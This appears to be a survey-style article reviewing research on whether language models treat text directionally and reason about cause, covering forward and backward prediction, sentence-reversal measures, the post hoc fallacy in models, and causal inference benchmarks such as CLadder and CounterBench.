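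Sahasrabudhe also proves that for any model and any collection of text, a relabelled model has exactly the same training loss on the reversed text, provided the tokeniser cuts the reversed text in the same places. However, the proof also reverses the direction in which the network reads, so the network still predicts each token from those that came before it in the original. The theorem therefore does not show that predicting backwards is equally easy to learn.

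A training objective that does not favor either direction can still produce a model that is sensitive to direction, because the model learns from text in which words and stories run in a particular order. Such a model will give a low probability to "book a is This", the reverse of "This is a book". Sahasrabudhe agrees that language is not statistically reversible and presents the paper as a theoretical position, without experiments. The argument is best read as a claim about where directionality comes from, not as evidence that models lack it.

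### Forward and backward models

Experiments can test whether text is about as easy to predict backwards as forwards in practice. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess either the next letter of a text or the previous one. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) recounts that Shannon thought guessing backwards felt much harder, but that the scores were only slightly worse.

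Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of networks that were identical except that one predicted the next token and the other the previous one. With networks of about 405 million parameters, the final loss in English was 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76%. In French the difference was 2.65%. Forward prediction also had a lower loss in the six other languages they tried. The gap grew as they lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens, and was much smaller in very small networks.

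A network of limited size may learn to predict text better in one direction than the other, even though an ideal predictor would do equally well in both. One explanation is that the two directions contain the same information but can require different amounts of computation. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard.

A model with slightly higher loss can be just as useful. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had higher perplexity when trained on reversed neuroscience papers than when trained on the same text in its normal order. Both did about equally well on BrainBench, which tests whether a model can tell real experimental results from altered ones.

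Luo and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work made faulty comparisons between models trained on forward and reversed text. Some studies left out the marker that begins a sequence, and others trained a new tokeniser on the reversed text, so the two models assigned probabilities to different strings of tokens. Luo and colleagues include Papadopoulos and colleagues in this criticism, although that paper's main experiment used one tokeniser per language and reversed the token order after tokenising.

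With these problems corrected, Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on 20 years of neuroscience papers, using forward, backward and scrambled token orders. The forward and backward models' perplexities on individual texts correlated at more than 0.99. The forward models were still slightly better, and their advantage grew with model size, though all the models were small. Models trained on scrambled tokens did far worse, which the researchers attribute to attention being biased toward certain positions, such as nearby tokens.

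### Reversing the sentences of a story

Comparing the probability an ordinary model gives a story with the probability it gives the same story told in reverse helps test whether the model tracks the order of events, because the two versions describe different sequences. Comparing a forward model with a backward model tests this less directly, since both assign probabilities to the same text.

Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, measures this by reversing the order of the sentences while leaving each sentence intact. Reversing individual tokens would mostly measure how ungrammatical the result is. For a text of four sentences, A, B, C and D, with L tokens in all, the measure per token is:

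Δ = [log P(A B C D) − log P(D C B A)] / L

Suppose a text has 60 tokens, and a model gives it a log-probability of −180 as written and −186 with its sentences reversed. Then Δ = 6/60 = 0.1 per token. Over the whole text, this difference makes the written order about 400 times as probable as the reverse. If Δ is zero, both orders are equally probable under the model, and if Δ is negative, the reverse is more probable.

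Sagawa had five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each write 100 causal and 100 non-causal texts. In one causal text, a glass slips from someone's hand, falls, breaks and leaves a wet stain. In a non-causal one, a library lends an atlas, hosts a chess tournament, displays photographs and receives a shelf. Each text has four sentences that start with the same noun phrase and use the simple past, without pronouns or connecting words that would reveal the order.

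Sagawa then computed Δ with two other models. With the smallest GPT-2, the causal texts tended to have a larger Δ in all five sets, and the difference was statistically significant in three. In those three, a random causal text had a larger Δ than a random non-causal one about 63% to 73% of the time. With Qwen3-4B, which is about 30 times as large, the difference was significant in all five sets. The effect is therefore consistent in direction, but the Δ values of the two groups overlap a good deal.

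### All 24 orders, and one missing space

A model may favour the written order of a text for reasons unrelated to cause. Another language model wrote the sentences in that order, and even in a list of unrelated facts some openings are more natural than others. To separate these influences from that of cause, Taguchi (2026), in *Separating causal texts from non-causal texts is not evidence of entropy production*, computed Δ for all 24 orders of each text's four sentences and ranked the written order among them on a scale from 0 to 1.

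In non-causal texts, any rank above 0.5 must come from something other than causal order. Taguchi calls this excess the authored component. The causal component is the further rise from non-causal to causal texts, and the causal share is:

causal share = causal component / (authored component + causal component)

For the largest GPT-2 model, the authored component was 0.104 and the causal component 0.250, so the causal share of their sum was 71%. The share was 93% for Qwen3-4B and between 71% and 93% for the three smaller GPT-2 models. These percentages describe how much of the written order's high rank is associated with the causal texts, not how often the measure identifies causal texts correctly.

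The only evidence that Sagawa's texts were causal was that a prompt had asked for causal texts. Taguchi therefore built two new sets of texts in which each text had a fixed causal graph, either a chain from A to D or no arrows. Models from two companies, neither of which made the model that wrote the texts, checked that each text matched its graph. The causal share was 64% to 100% on one set and 62% to 127% on the other. The share can exceed 100% because the written order of non-causal texts sometimes ranked below the middle.

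All these results depend on adding a space before the first word. Many tokenisers treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. Without the added space, the first token of sentence A has no space, while the first tokens of the other three sentences do. Reordering the tokens then produces text like "on the tile floor.The glass slipped", with a missing space in the middle and an extra one at the start. This happens in the 18 orders that do not start with sentence A, and models assign these sequences a low probability. The written order therefore ranks high in both causal and non-causal texts, and the causal share falls to between 0% and 21%.

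Taguchi made this choice in an earlier version of the paper, since withdrawn, and concluded that causal order explained little of the effect. The low figures were an artefact of token sequences that no tokeniser would produce. When Taguchi rearranged the sentences as ordinary text and retokenised the result, still without the leading space, the causal share was 62% to 111%. One or two tokens out of about 50 had reversed the conclusion, which is a reason for caution with any measure built on small differences in log-probability.

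### The dispute over entropy production

Sagawa calls the difference in log-probability, before division by L, an entropy production. In physics, entropy production compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. It is zero on average for a reversible process and positive for an irreversible one, such as a glass breaking. Sagawa extends the definition to text that a language model generates and shows that its average over such text cannot be negative. Sagawa hopes the quantity will eventually measure the irreversibility of the events that a text describes.

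Taguchi reproduces Sagawa's numbers but disputes that they support this interpretation. For a single text, nothing fixes the value of Δ that would correspond to a reversible process. Models such as LLaDA, which generate text by filling in masked tokens, can fill in the same text from left to right or from right to left. Taguchi compares Δ with the difference between the log-probabilities for these two orders. If all of a model's predictions fit a single probability distribution, the two log-probabilities must be equal, so for every text, zero is a natural reference point for the difference.

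This second quantity barely distinguished causal from non-causal texts. Across three groups of texts and two such models, its rank correlation with the causal label ranged from −0.15 to 0.05. The sentence-reversal measure, computed with the same two models, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.57. Taguchi concludes that a measure's ability to separate causal texts is not evidence that it is an entropy production. That seems right, but it doesn't undermine Sagawa's definition, which is based on mathematics and not on how well the measure sorts texts. Sagawa also doesn't claim that the measure gauges causal structure in general.

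Neither study can distinguish causal order from plain event order. In the causal texts, reading order, event order and causal order are the same, and in the non-causal texts the sentences have no natural order. A high Δ could therefore reflect knowledge that glasses break because they fall, or only familiarity with the usual sequence of falling and breaking. Separating the two would require a third kind of text, in which events follow a fixed order without causing one another, such as the stops on a railway line. Taguchi acknowledges that neither the original nor the new texts include any.

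## When models take sequence for cause

Causes do not come after their effects, so Anna's late train cannot have made her put on boots an hour earlier. But the order of the two events does not show that the boots delayed the train, since the snow accounts for both. Concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first is the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin for "after this, therefore because of this".

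Bayes' rule shows how much the order is worth. Suppose someone thinks it 10% likely that X caused Y, 10% likely that Y caused X, and 80% likely that neither caused the other, and then learns that X came first. If unrelated events fall in either order equally often, the probability that X caused Y becomes

0.10 × 1 / (0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.20

The order has doubled the probability that X caused Y, but X and Y are still four times as likely to have no causal link. The order is even weaker evidence if a confounder determines it, as the snow does for Anna's boots and her train. If such confounders accounted for the whole 80%, the probability that X caused Y would rise only to 11%.

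### Recovering causes from ordered data

Records of many mornings, unlike a single morning, can show whether Anna's boots make the train late. On snowy mornings the train is late just as often whether or not she wears them, so once we know it snowed, knowing about the boots doesn't help predict a delay. Causal discovery algorithms search data for such conditional independencies, but these usually don't determine the direction of every causal arrow. If A and C are independent given B, the data fit the chain A → B → C, the reverse chain, and a fork in which B causes both. Of these, only the first chain is possible if A happened first, then B, then C.

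Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, prove a result of this kind for text. Existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from sequences of tokens if the tokens have a temporal order and satisfy the standard assumptions of causal discovery. Causal discovery usually assumes that there are no hidden confounders, that a variable depends only on its direct causes given those causes, and that no two effects cancel out exactly. The first assumption is the hardest to guarantee. For example, if nobody had recorded the snow, an algorithm would draw an arrow from the boots to the delay.

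The theorem is about how each token depends on earlier tokens, so it does not imply that an algorithm can work out from a novel what led to the murder. It also uses reading order, which matches the order of events in a log but often not in a story. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on artificial sequences. The networks learned the conditional independencies required for causal discovery. They did so by ranking probabilities correctly, without matching their exact values.

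Sometimes there is only one record to work with, such as the alarms from two machines during a single failure. Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, use a language model's probabilities to find the causal direction between two such sequences, X and Y:

score(X → Y) = −log P(X) − log P(Y given X)

They calculate the same score with X and Y swapped and choose the direction with the lower score. Like the sentence-reversal measure, this compares the probabilities of the same material in two orders. The symbols in the sequences are arbitrary, so they average the scores over 1,111 random relabellings. They also repeat each sequence once, which makes patterns in short sequences easier for the model to pick up.

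Using Llama 3.2 3B, this method found the right direction for 91.9% of synthetic pairs, in which a randomly built machine had turned one sequence into the other. When asked directly for the direction, even Llama 3.3 70B was right only 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The method's accuracy rose with sequence length, from 78.9% for sequences of 16 to 41 symbols to 99.0% for those of 128 to 166. The method assumes that one process directly causes the other, so given two alarm logs with a shared hidden cause, it would still identify one log as the cause of the other.

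### From "before" to "because"

In 2024 two groups described shortcuts that led language models to causal conclusions the text did not support. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, studied what models infer from statements about time alone. They made up 100 events with names like "event12", so that no model could already know about them, and linked some of them in a hidden causal graph. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 36,000 short texts that stated only the order of events.

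For each pair in which X caused Y in the hidden graph, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to three claims: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other. This is how often it chose "X causes Y", depending on the wording:

| Wording in training | Tested as "X causes Y" | Tested as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

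The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test sentences. The model chose the claim only when the events appeared in the same order as in the training text. It had learned the order of mention and ignored the words "preceded" and "followed". The 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 did the same.

Using the opposite wording in 10% of the training statements made the model rely less on the order of mention. With the order fully mixed, the 7B model could use the time information. In 76.9% of pairs, it correctly judged that the later event did not cause the earlier one, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But models of all three sizes also committed the post hoc fallacy, inferring that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers. Larger models did so more often.

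That 33.3% is a low threshold, because a model that correctly ruled out the reverse direction and then guessed between the other two answers would say "the earlier event caused the later one" half the time. The increase with model size is stronger evidence of the fallacy, because the larger models were not significantly better at ruling out the reverse direction. The inference was also correct for every pair tested, since all of them were causal in the hidden graph, but Joshi and colleagues count it as an error because nothing in the training text justified it.

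The models did worse with statements that do imply a cause. After training on sentences saying that one event would not have happened without another, the 7B model drew the causal conclusion only 28.7% of the time, and the larger models were no better than chance.

Adding explicit statements to the fine-tuning data about which events did and did not cause others reduced the fallacy. For pairs that these statements did not cover, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "the earlier event caused the later one". Those pairs were causal, so the fine-tuning made the model more cautious without helping it find the right answer.

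### A story told backwards

Earlier tests on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested that sentence order affects causal answers. In one, by Hobbhahn and Lieberum, a blue ball hits a red ball, the red ball hits a green ball, and the green ball falls into a hole. The model has to say which ball started the chain. Swapping the first two sentences, so that the red ball came first, had a large effect on the largest GPT-3 model when the prompt contained no solved examples. Adding examples in the same swapped order almost removed the effect. But when the examples used one order and the question the other, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and in some tasks five examples gave worse results than one. The model seemed to copy the form of the examples. Hobbhahn and Lieberum did no significance tests, and they expected later models to solve these tasks.

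In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) used more natural stories and newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B). They linked random events into causal chains and had a language model write a sentence for each link. Each story was either forward, with causes first, or reversed, with effects first. There were about 2,500 stories, with chains of up to 20 events.

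One reversed story comes from the chain art exhibition → wine tasting → charity fundraiser. In its first sentence, a successful wine tasting attracts generous patrons and makes the fundraiser possible. In the second, the wine tasting happens because the art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated audience. The story therefore presents the fundraiser first, then the tasting, then the exhibition, which reverses both the chronological and the causal order.

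| Basis for the answer | Did the exhibition cause the fundraiser? | Did the fundraiser cause the exhibition? |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Yes, through the tasting | No |
| Whatever comes first in the text is the cause | No | Yes |
| What usually happens | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Whatever happened first is the cause | Yes | No |

Charities often hold exhibitions to raise money, so a model might infer from world knowledge that the fundraiser was the reason for the exhibition. This shortcut and the order of mention both give the wrong answers, so a mistake on this story would not show which one the model had used. The post hoc rule gives the right answers, because every earlier event in the chain is a cause of the later ones. To detect a model using that rule, the story would need an earlier event with no effect, such as the gallery repainting its door the week before. The reversed stories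 therefore test reliance on order of mention, which is a different error from the post hoc fallacy.

GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reversed ones, especially with long chains. The other two models showed the same pattern. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step or giving it solved examples hardly helped. Accuracy improved when GPT-4o wrote out the whole causal graph and the answer was read off the graph automatically, a method that worked as well for reversed stories as for forward ones. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the study, reports an improvement of about 50% over the other prompts on reversed stories. It plots the accuracies for both directions but does not list them. The improvement disappeared when GPT-4o was given its own graph along with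 the story and asked again.

Unclear writing does not explain the errors. Pairs of graduate students who did not know the original chains read a sample of 150 of these stories, and in 98% of cases both students reconstructed the chain exactly.

Yamin and colleagues also tested stories with forks and colliders. In one, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets, which together cause a traffic jam. The rain is a confounder, so a model that took sequence for cause might conclude that the outage caused the flooding. GPT-4o did only slightly worse on such stories than on simple chains, but that score covers all kinds of event pairs, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles pairs that only share a cause.

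### Stories that contradict world knowledge

A model can often answer a causal question about a story without using the story. In *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, Feng, Qu and colleagues studied OLMo and BLOOM, two open models whose training text is public, and found that they are good at recognising causal relations that occur often in that text. Relying on these familiar relations helps when a story follows the usual course of events, but can mislead the model when it doesn't.

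To test this, Yamin and colleagues took causal chains from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. They first asked the model whether each link was typical. About 5% of the relations conflicted with what it said, such as a chain leading from streambank erosion to higher prices. All the stories were in forward order, so reading order could not cause the errors. These are the percentages of correct answers from GPT-4o:

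| Story | Relation | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer from written graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Fits world knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model | Conflicts with it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Sentences from the web | Fits world knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Sentences from the web | Conflicts with it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar drop on the model-written stories, from 88.4% to 61.4% for direct answers.

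The results for model-written stories are more convincing than those for web stories. The web stories combine sentences from unrelated pages, so the sentences can be weakly connected. One story is supposed to show that bankruptcy leads to bad credit, then rejection, then anger. But the sentence about bad credit describes a lender rejecting a loan application, and the one about anger describes how a workplace-style bully reacts to rejection. A careful reader could deny that this text says bankruptcy causes anger.

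The graph's advantage also has a simpler explanation than better reading. The prompt told the model to put all the events into a single chain, in which every event is a cause of all the later ones. The model therefore could not answer that two events have no causal link, even when its world knowledge suggested this. When the true graphs contained forks and colliders, writing out the graph did not significantly improve accuracy.

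### Whether reasoning models still make these errors

In the extended version of the narrative study, Yamin and colleagues repeated the synthetic-story test with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and found no remaining gap between forward and reversed stories. Llama 3.1 70B, which is not a reasoning model, still did much worse on reversed ones. GPT-5 also did significantly better than the other models on stories that contradict world knowledge. These results cover only one reasoning model and short stories with explicit causal language. GPT-5's equal performance in both directions is much better evidence of actual reasoning than its occasional mistakes on forward stories, which Yamin and colleagues also take as a sign of it.

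Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested newer models on 4,145 passages with multiple-choice questions. They kept only cause-and-effect pairs that three models, including GPT-5, had agreed were not inherently causally linked when judging them without the passage, so a model had to find the link in the text. GPT-5 identified the cause or effect correctly 93.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 93.5%, compared with 95.8% for people. GPT-4o scored 87.9%, far above its results on the CauseNet stories with unusual links. The question format may explain part of this difference, since asking why something happened implies that it had a cause, whereas a yes-or-no question lets the model deny the link.

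The models did worse when they had to go beyond the causes stated in the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 82% on questions about the effect of a new action, where people scored 92.8%. On counterfactual questions, the models scored 72% and 73%, and people scored 91.0%.

One of the wrong options in METER reverses cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that Li and colleagues examined in more detail, chose it in 13.6% of its errors on questions about stated causes, or only about 1.4% of all its answers. It more often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage (45.6% of its errors), for example explaining a car crash by the street the car was on instead of its failed brakes. Some of these facts may be earlier events that the model mistook for causes, but METER doesn't count those separately. It also doesn't compare forward and reversed versions of a passage.

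Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Document Layout to Causal Topology*, address the confusion of sequence with cause more directly. Their system extracts events from a text and draws an arrow between two of them only if it can give a reason why one caused the other, not merely because they overlap or one follows the other. A second system, which builds causal structure into a model of about 8.6 billion parameters, outperformed GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on the team's own benchmark. That result doesn't show that the larger models' errors came from taking sequence for cause.

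No one appears to have directly retested models for the post hoc fallacy that Joshi and colleagues found. GPT-5's results on reversed stories do not show whether the fallacy persists, because in a causal chain the post hoc rule gives the right answer in both directions.

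## Formal causal inference and what test scores show

A model can follow a story about an exhibition and a fundraiser just by keeping track of the causal claims stated in the text. Formal causal inference is harder because the model must use a causal graph and some probabilities, or raw data, to work out what an intervention would do. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models can do this.

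### Competence or recitation

Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan took the optimistic side, based on behavioural evidence, in a 2023 paper subtitled "Opening a New Frontier for Causality". On this view, a model that correctly answers a wide range of causal questions has a useful causal ability, however it arrives at the answers.

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) replied that models only recite causal facts. They start from the theorem that no amount of observational data can determine what an intervention would do without causal assumptions. For example, a table of when Anna wears boots and when her train is late could fit either boots delaying trains or snow causing both. A system that only learns to predict its data should therefore learn only correlations.

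But text is unusual data, because some of it states causal facts. Someone could learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring temperatures at many altitudes, or by reading it on Wikipedia. A language model learns it by reading. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. They suggest that what people mean by understanding is learning from the measurements rather than from the article. That is a demanding standard, since most people also know from reading that smoking causes cancer.

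To prove the conjecture, a researcher would have to find the source of the causal facts in the training text, show that those facts were the answers that best reduced training error, and show that models give those answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, which makes the conjecture as hard to refute as to confirm. They also propose the more practical criterion that a model shows real understanding if it solves a problem from the description alone, without worked examples to imitate.

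Their own tests gave mixed results by that criterion. They asked questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 correctly and GPT-4 answered all 20, though GPT-4 may have seen the questions in an earlier version of the paper that was already public. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "quab" and "blaong", for which the paper gives no such warning. There were no facts about quabs to recite, so a strict version of the conjecture fails here. The results are still consistent with a looser version, in which the model has learned from text that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

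The dispute is therefore about how well models apply causal rules to unfamiliar cases. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) presents Corr2Cause, a test with more than 200,000 items. In each item, a model reads which variables correlate and decides whether a causal claim follows. A correlation between A and B is not enough to conclude that A causes B. But if A and C are independent, each correlates with B, and there are no hidden variables, then A and C must both be causes of B.

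Early models did poorly on Corr2Cause. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues split the task into the steps of a standard causal discovery algorithm and gave the model one step at a time. All five models they tested improved, and the gains persisted when they renamed the variables or paraphrased the claims. The models could apparently carry out the steps better than they could work them out on their own. Zečević and colleagues would not count this as understanding, because the prompt supplied the method.

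### How CLadder builds a question

The best-known test of formal causal inference is CLadder, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions. It picks a question type, a causal graph and the strengths of the causal links, then puts them into words with a story template and calculates the correct answer. The ten question types cover all three of Pearl's levels.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *CounterBench*, reprint a CLadder question about a candle. It takes five steps from graph to answer:

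1. The graph has two arrows: blowing out the candle → dark room, and wax in the candle → dark room.
2. The rule for the effect is: dark = blown out AND wax.
3. The question states that the candle has wax.
4. It asks whether the room would be dark if the man had not blown out the candle.
5. The program keeps the wax, sets "blown out" to false and applies the rule again. False AND true is false, so the answer is no.

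The question first describes a world with no unmentioned factors, which rules out a lamp. In another version, "having a brother" replaces blowing out the candle. The logic and the answer stay the same, but common sense no longer helps.

Most CLadder questions use probabilities instead of fixed rules. A common type concerns the average treatment effect, which is how much an intervention changes the chance of an outcome. If a confounder Z affects both X and Y, the calculation has to average over its values:

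P(Y given do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y given X and z) × P(z)

For Anna's boots, Z is snow, which falls on 20% of mornings. The sum is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20 whether or not she wears the boots, so the answer to "Do boots increase the chance of a delay?" is no.

### Scores above 90%, and a random forest at 87%

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the CLadder program to generate 9,866 new questions. They tested models released over several years, along with a random forest, a simple classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Some of their scores are shown below for two types of CLadder question and for CounterBench, a separate test by Chen and colleagues. Guessing would score about 50%.

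| Model | All CLadder questions | Candle-type counterfactuals | Collider questions | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8 | 48.6 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 70.1 | 56.9 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 94.7 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.7 | 52.1 |

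The random forest's inputs were surface features, such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether phrases like "increase" or "less likely" appeared. It had no representation of the causal graph. It could reach 87% because the program's questions follow regular patterns. In questions about treatment effects, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains seven. In collider questions, the answer is always "no" when the question is whether X affects Y and "yes" when it is whether X does not affect Y.

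Language models can learn such patterns too. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had scored between 52% and 64%. All four passed 80% after training on 2,000 CLadder examples and 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder data have circulated since 2023, and outsiders cannot check whether commercial models were trained on them. Clarke and colleagues conclude that these models' high scores most likely come from exposure to the data.

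Comparing the first two probabilities is the correct method when there is no confounder. CLadder's weakness is that a model rarely loses marks for failing to check for one. Such a model would get the question about Anna's boots wrong, because the train is late more often when she wears them, so the comparison gives "yes" when the answer is "no".

The scores by question type also do not fit the exposure explanation well. The collider questions have the simplest pattern, and the forest got every one right, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% on them with reasoning. A model that had absorbed CLadder's regularities should have learned that pattern. On the candle-type questions, the forest did no better than chance while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% with reasoning, so the forest's surface features cannot explain that score. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points, which would be surprising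 if the model were using a memorised shortcut, since it could apply one without reasoning first. Exposure is still possible, because a language model could have learned subtler patterns than the forest's features capture.

### What a competent reasoner does with half a question

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. When they removed the background statement, the description of the causal graph or both, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the first probability, the second or all of them, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues argue that a model doing formal causal inference should have fallen to 50% without the numbers.

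A competent reasoner would also lose little accuracy without the graph. Suppose a question without its graph reads: "The chance of recovery is 40% without the drug and 70% with it. Does the drug raise the chance of recovery?" A statistician would want to know about confounders, but if the only options are yes and no, the sensible answer is yes, which nearly always matches CLadder's answer key. Other questions don't need the graph at all. About a quarter of the set concerns only associations, such as overall probabilities and correlations, and in the candle question, the rule that follows the graph contains the same information.

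Missing numbers should lower accuracy more, but not all the way to 50%. If a question gives the recovery rate with the drug as 85% but omits the rate without it, and the missing rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, there is an 85% chance that the drug helps. Even with every number removed, a reasoner could still answer the collider questions, whose answers never depended on the numbers, and the candle-type questions, which contain no probabilities. These make up 14% of the set, so a reasoner who got them all right and guessed on the rest would score 57%.

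The models scored 61% to 71%, so they used other clues as well. One may be the story, because each story's causal effects have a fixed direction in CLadder's easy questions, and knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer.

A high score on CLadder is poor evidence of formal inference, because the deletions show that a model can get most of the answers right without it. Models may still use the graph when they have it, though. Changing a question so that its correct answer changes, or letting the model answer that it cannot tell, would be more informative.

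*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) did the first of these by adding a sentence to CLadder questions that asked the model to assume a different value for one of the stated facts. Accuracy fell by about 20% even for the best GPT, Llama and Phi models it tested. The added sentence also means more steps to solve the question, which could explain some of the drop, but in a parallel experiment with school arithmetic, models found altered three-step problems harder than original seven-step ones. That favours the parrot side of the dispute, though newer models have since overtaken the strongest one in the study, OpenAI's o1.

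Another way to learn more from each question is to have the model show its working. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) prompts the model to write down the formal expression, the graph's arrows and the calculation before answering yes or no.

In the critique's most damaging result, deleting a single token reversed GPT-5.2's performance on a question. Clarke and colleagues ran each question 100 times. The model always got this one right, but after they removed "hard" from "hard-working", it almost always got it wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time even before any deletion. These errors are not a sensible response to missing information. However, the experiment appears to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. On this type of question, its accuracy was 74.9% without reasoning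 and 99.1% with it, so the result probably reflects its immediate answers more than what it can work out.

### The unexplained failure on CounterBench

CounterBench contains 1,200 questions of the candle type, with invented words and longer chains of causes. Half of the answers are yes. In one question, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk, while a lack of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Skrim. Either Druk or Skrim is enough to cause Zimb. Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox. The model has to say whether Wrox would still occur without Nuv and Splee.

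Without Nuv there is no Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog. Plog leads to Skrim, then Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, so the answer is yes. A model that assumes "no cause, no effect" will answer no.

All the commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tested scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 answered 94.0% of CLadder's candle-type questions correctly but only 50.3% of CounterBench's. Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that success on CLadder does not generalise.

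The drop is real, but an inability to reason probably doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues had already raised the score of the much older GPT-4o from 52.8% to 89.4% with a prompt that set out the steps and gave worked examples. Two doctoral students who were given practice questions and guidelines averaged 97.75%. Examples and guidelines also teach the convention that an effect does not occur whenever its stated cause is absent. In ordinary English, "Nuv causes Druk" does not imply this.

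Because the answers are balanced, a model that misreads every question the same way can score exactly 50%. GPT-4o mini did something like this in Chen and colleagues' tests, giving the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. We cannot tell from the overall accuracies whether the newer models did the same.

CounterBench has surface patterns of its own, since the random forest scored 79.1% on it. The four open models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on CLadder also improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. If commercial models had learned CLadder's patterns in training, some of that benefit should have carried over to CounterBench, but it did not. The CounterBench results therefore weaken both the case that models can reason causally in any wording and the case that exposure explains the CLadder scores.

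### Two causes of one effect

Some tests have no answer key that could leak. They measure how probability judgments change from one question to the next. One such pattern, called explaining away, arises with a collider. For example, if Anna is late, learning that her train was on time makes it more likely that her alarm failed.

Suppose two independent causes each occur half the time, and either is enough to produce the effect. There are four equally likely combinations:

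| First cause | Second cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes |
| Present | Absent | Yes |
| Absent | Present | Yes |
| Absent | Absent | No |

Once the effect is known to have occurred, three combinations of the two causes remain possible. The first cause is present in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. If the second cause is then found to be present, two combinations remain, and the first cause is present in one. Its probability returns to 1/2 because the second cause fully accounts for the effect. If the second cause is found to be absent, the first must be present.

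Researchers usually measure explaining away as the difference between these last two cases:

P(first cause, given the effect and no second cause) − P(first cause, given the effect and the second cause)

Here it is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A value of zero or less means no explaining away.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave four models the same questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment, and reported the results in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* In one scenario, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Explaining away means judging one cause of a known effect less likely when another cause is present. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did this more strongly than the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged one cause more likely when the other was present.

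The students also wrongly treated the independent causes as related. When nothing is known about the effect, the presence of one cause should not change the probability of the other, but the students thought it made the other more likely. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro made the same error more strongly, while Claude 3 Opus came closest to treating the causes as independent. The experiment reversed the direction of each variable for some students, and this made no significant difference to their answers, which suggests that the error did not come from prior knowledge, such as that city dwellers tend to be less religious.

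Later models did better. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), 27 of 30 models explained away, and 24 did so more strongly than the students, whose score was 0.09. The 30 count some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. Eight of the 30 violated independence when they answered directly.

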